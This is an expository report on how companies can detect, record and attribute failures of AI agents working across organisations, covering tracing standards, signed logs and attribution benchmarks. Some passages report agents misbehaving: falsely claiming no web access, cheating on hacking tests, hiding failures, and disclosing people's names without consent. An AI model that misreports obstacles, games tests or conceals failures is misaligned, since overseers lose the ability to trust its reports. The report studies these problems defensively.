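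An agent's reports of trouble can mislead as well. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent called Quinn whose answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, repeatedly broke off with "An unknown error occurred". They attribute the interruptions to the company that hosts Quinn's model, but nothing in the message indicated this. Agents can also report obstacles that don't exist. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs, one agent wrongly reported that it had no web access. A company that receives only a message from another firm's agent, such as "no carrier was available", may have no way to tell whether the obstacle is real.

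### Loops, interventions and complaints

The remaining signals depend less on what an agent reports about itself. The software that runs an agent can count its steps and its tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, which the vendor charges for). The Agentic AI Foundation describes a sales agent at the company Port of Context that kept stopping mid-run. The problem looked like a faulty tool until someone counted tokens and found that the agent was loading enough text to hit a usage limit. The foundation recommends stopping or pausing a run when it exceeds a set limit on cost, steps or time.

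A cost ceiling catches expensive loops but can miss those that use few tokens. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages, and the exchange went on for at least nine days. It used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 7,000 a day. A single ordinary run can use hundreds of thousands, so no sensible cost ceiling would have stopped this exchange. Counting repeated exchanges or requiring an end date for every job would have been more useful.

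Shapira and colleagues tried this experiment because of an earlier false alarm. Two agents had been answering each other at length, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. In fact, a person had been joining in every few messages and prompting them to continue. This false alarm would look like a rescue in any count of human overrides.

Overrides are still worth recording, because a person who steps in has usually noticed something the software did not. MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and companies can record refusals at that point. But people refuse calls for many reasons, including a change of plan. And a person who approves every request out of habit will produce no overrides, however badly the agent is doing.

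A *near miss* is a run that comes close to a limit without crossing it. *AgentOps Observability for Failure Detection and Attribution* (Pei, 2026) proposes a standard way to record one. When software checks a run against a limit, it can record the result as "pass", "approaching", "violation" or "unknown", along with the measured value and the limit. If X needs parts by 18 March and a carrier expects to deliver them on the 17th, the result might be "approaching". Near misses are useful partly because real failures are rare, so a company can learn sooner by studying near misses too. But someone has to decide in advance how close to the limit a run must come to trigger the warning, and a firm that deliberately orders parts just in time will trigger it constantly.

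Complaints can reveal harms that nobody inside the run was measuring, but they can be a poor guide to the remedy. Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them had good reason to demand that it delete his. He then rejected each remedy and asked for a larger one, until Ash agreed to leave the shared chat server and stopped answering other users. Its owner stepped in more than an hour later and told it to stay.

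Some complaints are mistaken. After Ash wrote about the email incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials, but the person who had shared the secret had asked for the deletion. Complaints also miss harm that its victims cannot see, such as the high prices the five sellers' agents charged.

### Outcome, process or independent evidence

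Since no single signal is enough, a company has to decide which kind of evidence to use when judging whether a run failed. One view is that only the outcome matters. X can inspect the parts that arrive at its factory but not Y's agent, and it is paying for parts rather than good procedure.

A good result can come from a bad run. AgentLens, a 2026 study of software-writing agents cited by the Agentic AI Foundation, classed 10.7% of successful runs as a "lucky pass". In those runs, the agent had retried blindly, broken things that previously worked, or skipped verification.

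Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a much larger problem in tests of hacking skills. Across 22 models, agents passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Excluding passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still got some of their passes by cheating.

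A shortcut that got the parts once may not work next time, and it may have harmed someone else, like the team that lost its file. Someone who only wants the parts may not care how the agent got them, and so may miss both problems. Outcomes also tend to arrive late. By the time X sees that there are no parts, its production line may be about to stop.

Judging by process avoids some of this delay because software can check the steps during the run. The foundation's examples include whether the agent used approved tools, verified its result, stayed within budget and left private data alone. But a run can follow every rule and still fail, as the parts order would have done after a word-for-word read-back. Odd behavior doesn't always signal failure either, since successful agents may repeat a query several times for good reason.

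Misconduct is also hard to spot in a trace, even for someone who has all of it. AISI used a language model to search its traces for cheating and improved this monitor several times, mainly to reduce false alarms. AISI still presents its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of cheating that its review tool found in older test records, but this check could not find cases the tool had missed. In a run between companies, Y and Z would also have to give X their traces before X could check anything.

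A third approach gives most weight to evidence from sources other than the agent under examination. Pei makes the most detailed proposal of this kind, in a draft submitted in July 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft defines a common format for recording what happens in a run. Each record identifies who acted, the type of event and its status ("started", "ok", "error", "cancelled" or "unknown"). The format includes record types for handoffs, checks, recovery attempts and human interventions.

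Records can also carry a label showing where the evidence came from. "Observed" evidence comes from watching an event directly, "self-reported" evidence is an agent's own account, and "derived" evidence is a conclusion from other records. Pei requires software to treat an agent's explanations as untrusted, because an agent or tool might hide a failure or frame another participant. When the evidence conflicts, software that diagnoses failures should prefer what a tool or a separate checker observed. In the email case, Ash's claim that the secret was gone would be self-reported evidence, and the email on the provider's website would be observed evidence.

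The draft distinguishes the event that reveals a failure from the event that caused it. X's production line stopping would reveal the problem in the parts order, but it would not show that X's factory caused it.

These labels only help if companies apply them honestly. The label for the source of evidence is optional, and the company that writes the record applies it. If Y marks an event as "observed", X still has only Y's claim that this is true. The draft also leaves each application to set its own limits, so it would not have defined "deadline". Y's agent could still have recorded its acceptance of the order as "ok". The draft is an early proposal, with a single author and no claim yet that different companies' systems can exchange these records. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless someone updates or replaces it.

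Independent evidence of the outcome still seems the best basis for deciding whether a run failed. It avoids the weakness of self-reports, and some of it, such as a delivery scan or a bank record, is often available without access to anyone's agent. Process checks are more useful as early warnings, particularly at handoffs, where a mistake is still easy to correct.

### How many alerts are real

Even a fairly accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 2% of a marketplace's 10,000 runs fail, giving 200 failures and 9,800 successes. A signal that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes raises 160 true alerts and 490 false ones. Only about a quarter of the 650 alerts are real, and the signal misses the other 40 failures.

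In general, if a share p of runs fail, and the signal flags a share s of the failures and a share f of the successes, the chance that an alert is real is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When p is 2%, false alarms matter more than missed failures. With a 5% false alarm rate, only 29% of alerts would be real even if the signal caught every failure. To make half the alerts real while catching 80% of failures, the marketplace would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 1.6%.

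A signal that is usually wrong can still be useful. The marketplace has to review about four alerts for each failure it finds. If reviews always come in time to save the order, they are worth doing when a failed order costs more than four reviews. A failure that stops a production line easily costs that much, but a late box of pens may not. The absence of an alert is also informative, since only about 0.4% of unflagged runs fail, compared with 2% overall.

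The marketplace could also wait until two signals flag the same task. If both have the same accuracy and err independently, both will flag 128 failures and about 25 successes, so 84% of the remaining alerts are real. However, the marketplace now misses 72 failures instead of 40. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because two monitors that run on the same model may well miss the same problems, just as two agents on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks.

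The share of runs that go wrong matters as much as the quality of the signal. If a cheating monitor were equally accurate for two models, and each cheated as often in practice as in Gray Swan's tests, about 11% of alerts would be real for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8% of runs, and about 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8%. Rates from 25 test scenarios can't be assumed to hold for purchasing orders, but the comparison shows why a vendor's claim that its monitor is "80% accurate" means little unless you know which agents it will monitor.

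### The parts order, signal by signal

Status signals, the agents' own reports, and limits on loops or costs would all have missed the late parts. Every task state was "completed", the tools returned no errors, and the status of OpenTelemetry's spans would have stayed Unset. Each agent's report was accurate given the information it had. The run was too short and cheap to trigger any limit.

The first chance to catch the mistake came when X's agent placed the order. If X had required a person to approve the tool call, that person would have seen "deadline: 14 March" and probably approved it, since anyone at X would read "deadline" the same way X's agent did.

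The skipped read-back was the earliest signal that occurred. The marketplace and X's agent, which was due to receive the read-back, could both have detected the omission when Y's agent accepted the order, before anyone booked freight. But it would have shown only that Y's agent had skipped a step, and a busy marketplace might well have ignored it if most orders without a read-back turn out fine. If Y's agent had read the order back word for word, even this signal would have been absent.

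The freight booking offered a better chance. Parts that leave on 14 March by three-day freight arrive on the 17th. A monitor that compared this date with X's deadline would have forecast what Pei's draft calls a "violation", which is more serious than a near miss. It would have done so before the parts left, when X could still have paid for faster freight, asked Y to dispatch earlier or bought the parts elsewhere. The check is simple arithmetic and needs no access to any agent's reasoning.

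A check of the final result would have caught the failure at the end of 14 March if it had tested whether the parts had reached the factory. By then the parts were already on the road, but X would have had up to three days' notice that they were late, and perhaps enough time to borrow stock or rearrange production. A check that looked only for an accepted order and a freight booking would have missed the failure.

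X's complaint would probably have come last, after the missing parts had begun to disrupt production, but it might still have been the first sign of trouble that Y and Z saw.

The date comparison would have given X the most useful warning, but no company could make it, because Z knew when the parts would arrive and only X knew when it needed them.

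## Joining the records of separate organisations

The date comparison that could have saved the parts order needs two records held by different companies. Someone would have to build a *joined trace*, a single trace assembled from several organisations' records. Engineers have joined records inside single companies for years. This is harder across companies that don't fully trust each other, and harder still when someone needs to know who authorised an action as well as what happened.

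### Passing an identifier along

Tracing work through several systems depends on a number that travels with it. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), the standard for this on the web, puts the number in a header, which is a line of information attached to a web request. The header has four parts separated by dashes:

00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

The opening "00" is the version. The long number is the trace ID, which stays the same throughout the job. The shorter number is the parent ID, which identifies the step that sent this request. The final "01" means the sender may have recorded that step.

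OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes how software uses the header. In the parts order, X's agent would pick a random trace ID and give its own span (the record of one operation) an ID too. It would attach both to the order it sends to Y. Y's software would open a new span, copy the trace ID and note X's span as the parent. When Y hands the shipment to Z, it would pass on the same trace ID but put its own span ID in place of X's. The three companies would then hold these records, with the IDs shortened here:

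| Holder | Trace ID | Own span | Parent span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 4bf9 | a1 | none |
| Company Y | 4bf9 | b2 | a1 |
| Company Z | 4bf9 | c3 | b2 |

Anyone with all three companies' records can match them by trace ID and put them in order by following the parent IDs, even if the companies' clocks differ. But the header carries only the IDs. The records stay where each company wrote them, so X still has to persuade Y and Z to hand theirs over.

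### What breaks at the company boundary

The chain of identifiers often breaks before anyone asks for the records. According to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025), this usually happens because a system along the way loses the identifiers or restarts the trace with new ones. If Y restarts the trace, its records still match Z's, but neither set matches X's.

Many companies deliberately stop trace identifiers from passing between organisations. OpenTelemetry suggests ignoring or cleaning identifiers from untrusted sources and not sending internal ones to outside services. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advise companies not to accept identifiers from outside the service's trust boundary, for example by dropping the headers at the firewall. Otherwise, an attacker could reuse trace IDs to mix unrelated records, or mark every request for recording and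 run up the victim's bill. W3C allows a service to restart a trace for privacy reasons but asks vendors to keep restarts to a minimum.

A company that follows the security advice therefore cuts the trace where a joined trace needs it to continue. A marketplace could get around this by treating its members as trusted for tracing only. Alternatively, Y could start its own trace and store X's identifier beside it, so that someone could match the two later. W3C also plans a way to send identifiers back with a response, which would let Y tell X which trace to ask for.

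Sampling causes more gaps. Recording every trace is expensive, so many systems keep only a fraction. If X, Y and Z each keep a random 10% and choose independently, all three will have records for only 0.1% of orders (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all apply the same rule to the shared trace ID, such as keeping IDs in a certain range, they will have complete records for 10% of orders. The "01" in the header is also meant to help, but W3C treats it as a recommendation that the receiving company may ignore.

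According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, software that follows the project's conventions records the full text of prompts and tool results only when the operator opts in. With the default settings, an investigator could have a complete chain of spans from X to Z without the word "deadline" appearing in any of them.

An agent's records do not always match what its computer did. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) compares the commands an agent reported with the programs that actually ran. Because blaming the wrong agent can be worse than admitting ignorance, the system links a command to a program only if exactly one candidate fits. In tests, it correctly made no link when several candidates fitted. But when evidence of the right program was missing and a wrong one was the only candidate left, it linked the command to the wrong program. An investigator who has records from X and Y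 but not Z could make a similar mistake, since the fault will tend to appear to lie with X or Y. The monitoring also added between 62% and 409% to the running time of three test workloads.

### Who authorised which action

A trace shows which step led to which, but not whose authority the agent was acting on at each step. Mishra and Sharad (2026) proved in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary logs are sometimes not enough to determine this. They use "delegation" to mean a lasting permission that a person or service gives to an agent. One delegation can produce many separate traces, and an agent may work under several delegations at once.

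Suppose X's purchasing agent has two. The production manager has told it to keep the line stocked, and the sales manager has told it to find out whether X can fill a customer's order. Its log for the morning contains four events:

| Event | Action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read stock levels | A |
| 2 | Read the customer's contract | B |
| 3 | Send a message to Company Y | B |
| 4 | Place an order with Company Y | A |

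The delegations may follow the traces, so that events 1 and 4 belong to the production manager's task and events 2 and 3 to the sales manager's. Or the agent may have done all the reading for the sales manager and all the dealing with Y for the production manager. The log would be identical in both cases. If the message in event 3 revealed the customer's contract terms, X can't tell from this log which manager's permission was too broad. Trace B doesn't show which, because something in the contract may have prompted the agent to contact Y under its purchasing authority.

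The general proof is short. Let E be the events, C the causal links between them, A their recorded attributes (who acted, what they did, when) and R the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log is the output of a function that leaves R out:

F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A)

Two different assignments R and R′ give the same output, so no analysis of the log alone can recover the right one. With two delegations and four events there are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, or 14 if each delegation covers at least one event. (Mishra and Sharad's own six-event illustration contains a slip, since the two groupings it contrasts pick out the same events, but the proof doesn't depend on it.)

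The proof assumes that nothing in the log encodes the delegation. It would not apply if X's agent had noted whose instruction it was following. Even when the proof applies, investigators may often guess right, because they can interview the two managers and may find one assignment far more plausible.

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation when the agent acts. A gateway, software placed between the agent and its tools, gives each delegation an ID tied to the authenticated person who issued it, and attaches that ID to every tool call. A session number would not be enough, because retries and helper agents start new sessions under the same delegation. When one agent passes authority to another, the gateway records which delegation the new one came from. If it can't identify the delegation, it writes "unknown" instead of leaving a blank. It also translates different tools' commands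 into a few common verbs, such as "read" and "share".

They tested the alternatives on three kinds of simulated work, with 3,000 runs of each. Grouping events by trace alone recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when an agent consulted several tools in parallel, and 4% when it retried often. It recovered all the events when agents worked in teams, but only because each delegation in that simulation happened to form a single connected trace. Methods that also grouped events by time did much better on this measure, but typically left from about a hundred to more than 100,000 possible groupings.

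The gateway's score was perfect by construction, since its records also served as the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how badly the alternatives can do, but it is little evidence of how a gateway would perform in a real company. The gateway's overhead looks small. In a trial with about 70,000 events from real tool calls, it added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. It cannot record actions that bypass it.

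Y's sales agent acts on Y's authority, even when it handles an order from X. A joined record therefore has to distinguish sending an order from granting permission, or it will look as if X authorised everything Y did. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the trace carries delegation IDs and their parents, including across organisations, but it reports no performance results.

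### Signed records and a shared log

Even with the right identifiers, X needs to be able to trust the records that Y and Z provide. For companies that operate under shared rules, Reid and colleagues propose a joint audit record with three parts: an identity system, signed records from each participant, and a log that nobody can alter without detection.

The identity system ties each agent to a principal that any counterparty can verify. Without it, investigators could trace a fault to an agent that no participant admits to owning. The system would also stop an agent with a bad history from returning under a new name. Reid and colleagues warn that different vendors' identity systems may not work together, and that no institution clearly has the job of connecting them. Identifying an agent's principal also doesn't establish which model the agent was running on or what instructions it had.

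Each company then digitally signs the record of what its own agents did. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

To make the log tamper-evident, engineers usually use a *hash*, a short fingerprint of a text that changes if anyone alters a single character. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th record and H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If Y later rewrites its fifth record, the fifth hash and all later ones no longer match. But a company that keeps the only copy of the log could recompute every hash after the change. The other participants therefore need their own copy of the latest hash, or a log that all of them can see.

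Suppose Y's part of the log has a signed entry, "order accepted, deadline 14 March". X can use it to show that whoever held Y's key committed to those words and that nobody has changed them since. Reid and colleagues stress that this does not prove the recorded action happened. It also doesn't prove that Y recorded everything, that nobody had stolen its key, or that its agent meant the same thing by "deadline" as X's agent did. Signed records from both companies would have been excellent evidence of the misunderstanding, but they would not have prevented it.

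The content of the signed record therefore matters more than the cryptography. Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of a transaction's terms before committing to it. If the marketplace's form had separate fields for dispatch and arrival, Y's agent would have had to give a date for each, and X's agent could have compared the arrival date with its own. If both companies sign that form, neither can easily deny its terms later. This works for handoffs, which both companies observe, but X must still rely on Y's account of events inside Y's own systems.

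Signing records of agents' tool calls adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Aegis that checks each tool call against a company's rules and writes a signed, hash-linked record of it. The whole process added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. But the records identified only the agent that made the call, not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

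### What an auditor needs

A log can be authentic and still useless for deciding what went wrong. Nian and colleagues set out five properties that a record needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict, and compared them with existing research and tools:

| Property | What it lets an auditor establish | Example from the parts order | Common gap in existing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The exact wording of Y's acceptance | They log that a call took place but omit its inputs or results |
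| Lifecycle coverage | The context of an action | Whether Y's agent tried to read the terms back and failed | They rarely identify retries, approvals and handoffs |
| Policy checkability | Whether the action broke a rule | Whether a read-back came before the acceptance | They can block an action at the time, but seldom support a check afterwards |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind the action | The chain from X's buyer to Z's freight booking | They show the agent that acted but lose whoever started the chain |
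| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Whether Y edited its log after X complained | Only two of the approaches surveyed protect records cryptographically |

No earlier work covered all five properties. Lifecycle coverage and evidence integrity were the most neglected. A survey of 17 monitoring tools for agents partly addressed the first three but had no mechanism for the other two. One earlier system protected integrity strongly with hash-linked records, but it tracked a model from training to deployment rather than an agent's tool calls and handoffs.

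Nian and colleagues also prove that if checking a rule requires information that none of the relevant records contains, nobody can tell from those records whether an agent complied. Suppose, for example, that the marketplace's log has a field for acceptances but none for the read-backs its rule requires. An order without a read-back then looks the same as an order with one, however many entries the log holds. Even with such a field, a blank could mean that Y's agent skipped the step or that the software failed to record it. Explicit entries for the start and end of each step would help to distinguish the two.

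Each of the five properties can fail while the other four hold. For example, Y could keep a full, signed account of its own agent's conduct that complies with every rule, but X still couldn't connect it to X's order if nothing in the account referred to that order.

Some evidence survives without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical marks in each agent's text, so that someone with the right keys can tell which agent wrote which part. In tests, it assigned 82–87% of the text to the correct agent. It can't recover a missing tool call or show whether an agent broke a rule, and the companies would have to share the keys with investigators.

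### What companies will not share

Companies may refuse to share their records. X doesn't want Y to know how much a stopped production line would cost it, because Y could raise its price. Y doesn't want X to see its sales agent's instructions, which may include the lowest price it will accept. All three companies hold data about customers who never agreed to have it shared.

Even ordinary tracing can expose one company's data to others. Companies can attach extra data to a trace, such as a customer number. OpenTelemetry calls this data "baggage" and warns that software may add it automatically to most of a service's outgoing requests, including those to other companies, which can then pass it on.

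One reply is to disclose only the handoffs. X and Y have both already seen the messages that passed between them, so a signed copy reveals nothing new to either. IBM documents a gateway setting that works on a similar principle, sending the trace ID to outside servers but withholding data about tenants and users.

In the parts order, the handoffs alone would have been enough to compare the dates, since X's message to Y contained the deadline and Z's booking confirmation to Y would normally have given the arrival date. But whoever compares the dates has to see both handoffs, and X was not party to the one between Y and Z. Y could release just the arrival date, or a neutral body such as the marketplace could make the comparison. Reid and colleagues also mention cryptographic methods that certify a claim, such as that a buyer has sufficient funds, without revealing the data behind it. Such methods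 might let Z certify that a shipment will miss a deadline without revealing its route or customer.

A list of handoffs still reveals who deals with whom and how often, which competitors would like to know. The list also doesn't show why an agent misread something. To find that out, an investigator would need to see how Y's agent interpreted the order.

Sealed records are meant for that case. Each company keeps its full records private and puts only their hashes in the shared log. If there is a dispute, Y opens the relevant record to an arbitrator, who checks it against the hash, so Y can't substitute a more flattering version. Y should add random text to each record before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry, such as a price, by trying every possibility.

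Y could still refuse to open a record or claim to have lost it. The hash would show that the record once existed, but not what was in it. The participants therefore need to agree in advance who can require a record to be opened, and what an arbitrator may conclude if a company doesn't produce it. Sealed records also don't help while an order is under way, because nobody reads them until something has gone wrong.

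The two replies work best together. A limited group can read the handoff records during the run, and all other records stay sealed unless there is a dispute. This seems acceptable for companies that trade regularly under a marketplace's rules. It would help little when agents meet once on the open web and have no agreed arbitrator.

### Where the standards stand

The basic trace identifier has been settled since February 2020, when Trace Context first became a W3C Recommendation, the final stage of the organisation's standards process. In August 2025, an updated version and a separate standard for baggage were still candidates, which W3C expected to finish by the end of 2025 and by mid-2026 respectively. Both cover the data that travels with a request. According to the working group's charter, which runs to August 2027, users can't build complete traces across different tools because there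 is no defined format for trace data. The group's mission includes a format for sharing such data, but neither of the two specifications it has promised would provide one.

OpenTelemetry is working on a common vocabulary for agents' activities, so that two companies would use the same name for a tool call. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". In June 2026 the project moved this work to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. In the meantime, the project has told makers of existing tools not to change the version they use by default. Two companies can both follow OpenTelemetry and still label the same event differently.

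At the IETF, Pei's draft format would fill part of the gap that W3C describes, but it is still only a proposal.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, a response to NIST's request for public comment on agent security, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 existing security frameworks against 193 threats to groups of agents. They expected an average of at least 2 on a three-point scale, but the frameworks averaged 1.34 on data leakage, one of the two lowest results. The scores are only a rough guide because an AI model drafted the list of threats, though human experts checked it. Still, the scores suggest that current frameworks offer companies little guidance on what they can safely share.

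### The stock market's audit trail

Stock markets have already faced a version of this problem. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in well under an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and note that trading algorithms were among the suspected contributors. The records were spread across many exchanges and brokers, and staff at the two federal market regulators took nearly five months to publish their reconstruction of the event.

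In 2012 one of those regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a central database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks each order for US-listed shares and options from when a customer places it until it is filled or cancelled. When one firm passes an order to another, both report the handoff and the system matches the two reports. The database holds orders and trades, but firms don't have to reveal the strategies behind them.

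The SEC approved the plan for it in 2016, the first contractor lost the job in 2019, and brokers began reporting only in 2020, ten years after the crash. The central system has cost well over $100 million a year to run, and brokers also pay for their own reporting.

Disputes over confidentiality and cost continued after the system was running. Critics feared that a single database of investors' identities would attract hackers. The SEC dropped the requirement to collect Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring individual investors' names, addresses and years of birth. That July, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's order on how exchanges and brokers should share the costs.

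The audit trail shows that competitors can report their handoffs to a common system without exposing how they make decisions. But share orders are much easier to standardise than agents' messages. An order has a price, a quantity and one of a limited number of types, whereas two agents can agree on a "deadline" and mean different days. The SEC also had the power to compel every broker to take part. The marketplace in the parts order could make signed handoff records a condition of trading, but the record would stop if Z subcontracted the delivery to a carrier outside the marketplace.

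## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Suppose X, Y and Z hand over all their records, and an investigator joins them into one complete trace of the parts order. The trace shows what each agent did, but someone still has to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. This task is called *failure attribution*. Researchers have studied it mainly to help developers debug their own systems. They define the step at fault in two ways, which identify different companies in the parts order.

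### The decisive error and the point of no return

Most researchers look for the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, express this as a formula. Let Z be the outcome of a run, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. Let τ⁽ⁱ⁾ be the run that would have followed if somebody had corrected step i and let everything after it unfold from there. Then

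decisive step = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

The agent at fault is the one that acted at that step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, which could be called the point of no return. Let bₜ be the beginning of the run, up to and including step t, and let c be any feasible way for the run to continue from there. In the same notation,

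point of no return = min { t : Z(bₜ + c) = 1 for every feasible c }

The decisive error and the point of no return are different steps when one agent makes a mistake and another agent, whose job is to catch it, misses it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice two steps later. The invention is the decisive error, but the point of no return is the verifier's lapse, because the run could still have recovered until then.

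In the parts order, X's ambiguous message is the decisive error only because it came first. Either clearer wording in that message or a clear read-back by Y's agent would have saved the order, so both steps pass the test in the formula.

The point of no return came when Y's agent accepted without reading back the terms. The order was still recoverable after X's message, because the marketplace's rules required Y's agent to confirm the terms. After Y's agent accepted, no other agent had a duty to check the date.

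That verdict depends on what counts as "feasible". Y might have happened to dispatch the parts three days early, and they would have arrived on time. If lucky outcomes like this count as feasible, failure became inevitable only later, perhaps on 14 March itself with the parts still in Y's warehouse. Chen and colleagues avoid this by telling investigators to consider each agent's role, but their formula does not include roles, so two investigators could both use it and still disagree.

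The choice of definition matters little inside one company, where the same engineers can clarify the message and enforce the read-back, but between X and Y it determines which company gets the blame. A marketplace that wants to use attribution in disputes should pick a definition in advance, because after a failure each company will prefer the definition that blames the other.

Neither choice is obviously right. Choosing the decisive error shows where the trouble began but excuses a careless checker. Choosing the point of no return gives companies a reason to carry out the checks they have promised, but also a reason not to promise any.

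### The first benchmark

Most work on attribution starts from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. It consists of 184 failed runs, each labeled with the single agent and single step that experts agreed were at fault. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of agents, produced 58 of the runs. The other 126 came from teams that a system called CaptainAgent assembled automatically. The tasks were general questions that required web searches and other tools.

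The simplest methods give a language model the log of a run and ask it where the error was. The model may see the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it picks a step, or repeatedly choose which half contains the error. According to the scores Liao and colleagues list, these methods found the right step in 5–7% of runs on the hand-designed teams, where random guessing would find it in about 4%. On the automatically assembled teams, they found it in 16–18% of runs, slightly less often than random guessing would (19%).

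They were better at finding the agent than the step. A model that saw the whole log named the right agent in 48% of runs with hand-designed teams and 60% of the other runs, compared with 12% and 29% for random guessing. Long logs made the exact step much harder to find. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DCFA* that accuracy on Who&When fell from around 15% for logs of ten steps to almost zero for logs of nearly a hundred.

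Part of the difficulty is that the logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues concluded that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably find the fault from the log.

### TraceElephant: complete traces

In April 2026 Chen and colleagues released their own benchmark, TraceElephant, which records both sides. They ran three systems a total of 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed: 91 from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and the researchers treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components.

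A program placed between the agents and their language models copied every request and response. Each trace therefore shows the instructions, messages and tool results an agent had when it acted. Each trace also comes with a description of the system and a working copy of it that researchers can rerun.

Three annotators with experience in debugging such systems labelled the runs independently. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed, and checked samples of one another's work. In the first round, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These are respectable figures for such a hard task, but experts with complete traces and a common definition still disagreed about a fair number of steps.

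The best method that used only the recorded trace was an agent that could browse the trace and open the input and output of any step. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When given the correct answer to the original task, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the answer, the figures were 59.1% and 26.1%.

Chen and colleagues then hid parts of the trace:

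| What the investigating agent could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without the system's description | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Full traces were reportedly 22% better than outputs alone for finding the agent that caused a failure and 76% better for finding the step. These are relative gains, equivalent to about 12 and 13 percentage points.

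Without a record of an agent's inputs, it is hard to tell whether the agent made a mistake or was given wrong information. If Y's agent wrote "dispatch on 14 March", that output alone would not show whether X had asked for dispatch that day or Y's agent had misread an arrival date.

For the replays, the investigating agent first proposed up to three possible errors and the correct output for each. It then re-ran the system to the suspected step, changed the request to steer the agent away from the mistake, and watched the next three steps. Chen and colleagues stopped there because corrected runs often failed later for other reasons, so the replays could show that a correction improved the next few steps, but not that it would have made the run succeed. The replays raised step accuracy by only three percentage points.

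Errors near the start were the hardest to find in Magentic-One's runs. Step accuracy was 8% when the fault lay in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. Early planning mistakes may have no visible effect until much later. Cases like the parts order may therefore be hard to trace, because X's message and Y's omission both came near the start and the damage appeared at the end.

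### How the newest methods work

A failed run usually contains many wrong statements, most of which repeat or build on an earlier one. A model that judges steps one at a time can easily pick a repetition as the cause instead of the original error. Two methods from autumn 2026 therefore reconstruct how the error spread before selecting a step as the cause.

EMFA, a method from Liao and colleagues (October 2026), works backwards from the step where the failure becomes visible. A language model identifies the earlier steps that supplied the information used there, then goes through them in order and marks where an error appears, where agents pass it on and where somebody corrects it. In the parts order, EMFA would start from the late arrival and work back through the freight booking and the dispatch date to Y's acceptance and X's message.

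EMFA also searches separately for loops, in which agents keep trying to solve the same problem without making progress. Each search proposes at most two steps, and the model then judges which repair would have prevented the failure. Removing the search that traces errors cut step accuracy on Who&When's hand-designed teams from 33% to 2%, and removing the search for loops cut it from 50% to 33% on the automatically assembled teams.

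Wang and colleagues (September 2026) start with a list of every visible mistake in the run, including harmless ones. A language model then draws a graph of the causes and effects around those mistakes. It links one step to a later one only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. The model then uses the graph to pick a suspected cause of the failure.

The method, called DCFA, then tests the steps linked to the suspect. The model writes a corrected version of the run and predicts the result if only the first i steps had been correct. If S(i) measures how close this predicted result is to the right answer, the contribution of step i is

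ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

If the predicted result scores 0.4 with the first eleven steps corrected and 0.9 with the first twelve corrected, the twelfth step contributes 0.5. The search moves along the graph to the steps with the largest contributions, and the model chooses among those. The whole process takes about 300 seconds per run, compared with 15 for showing a model the whole log.

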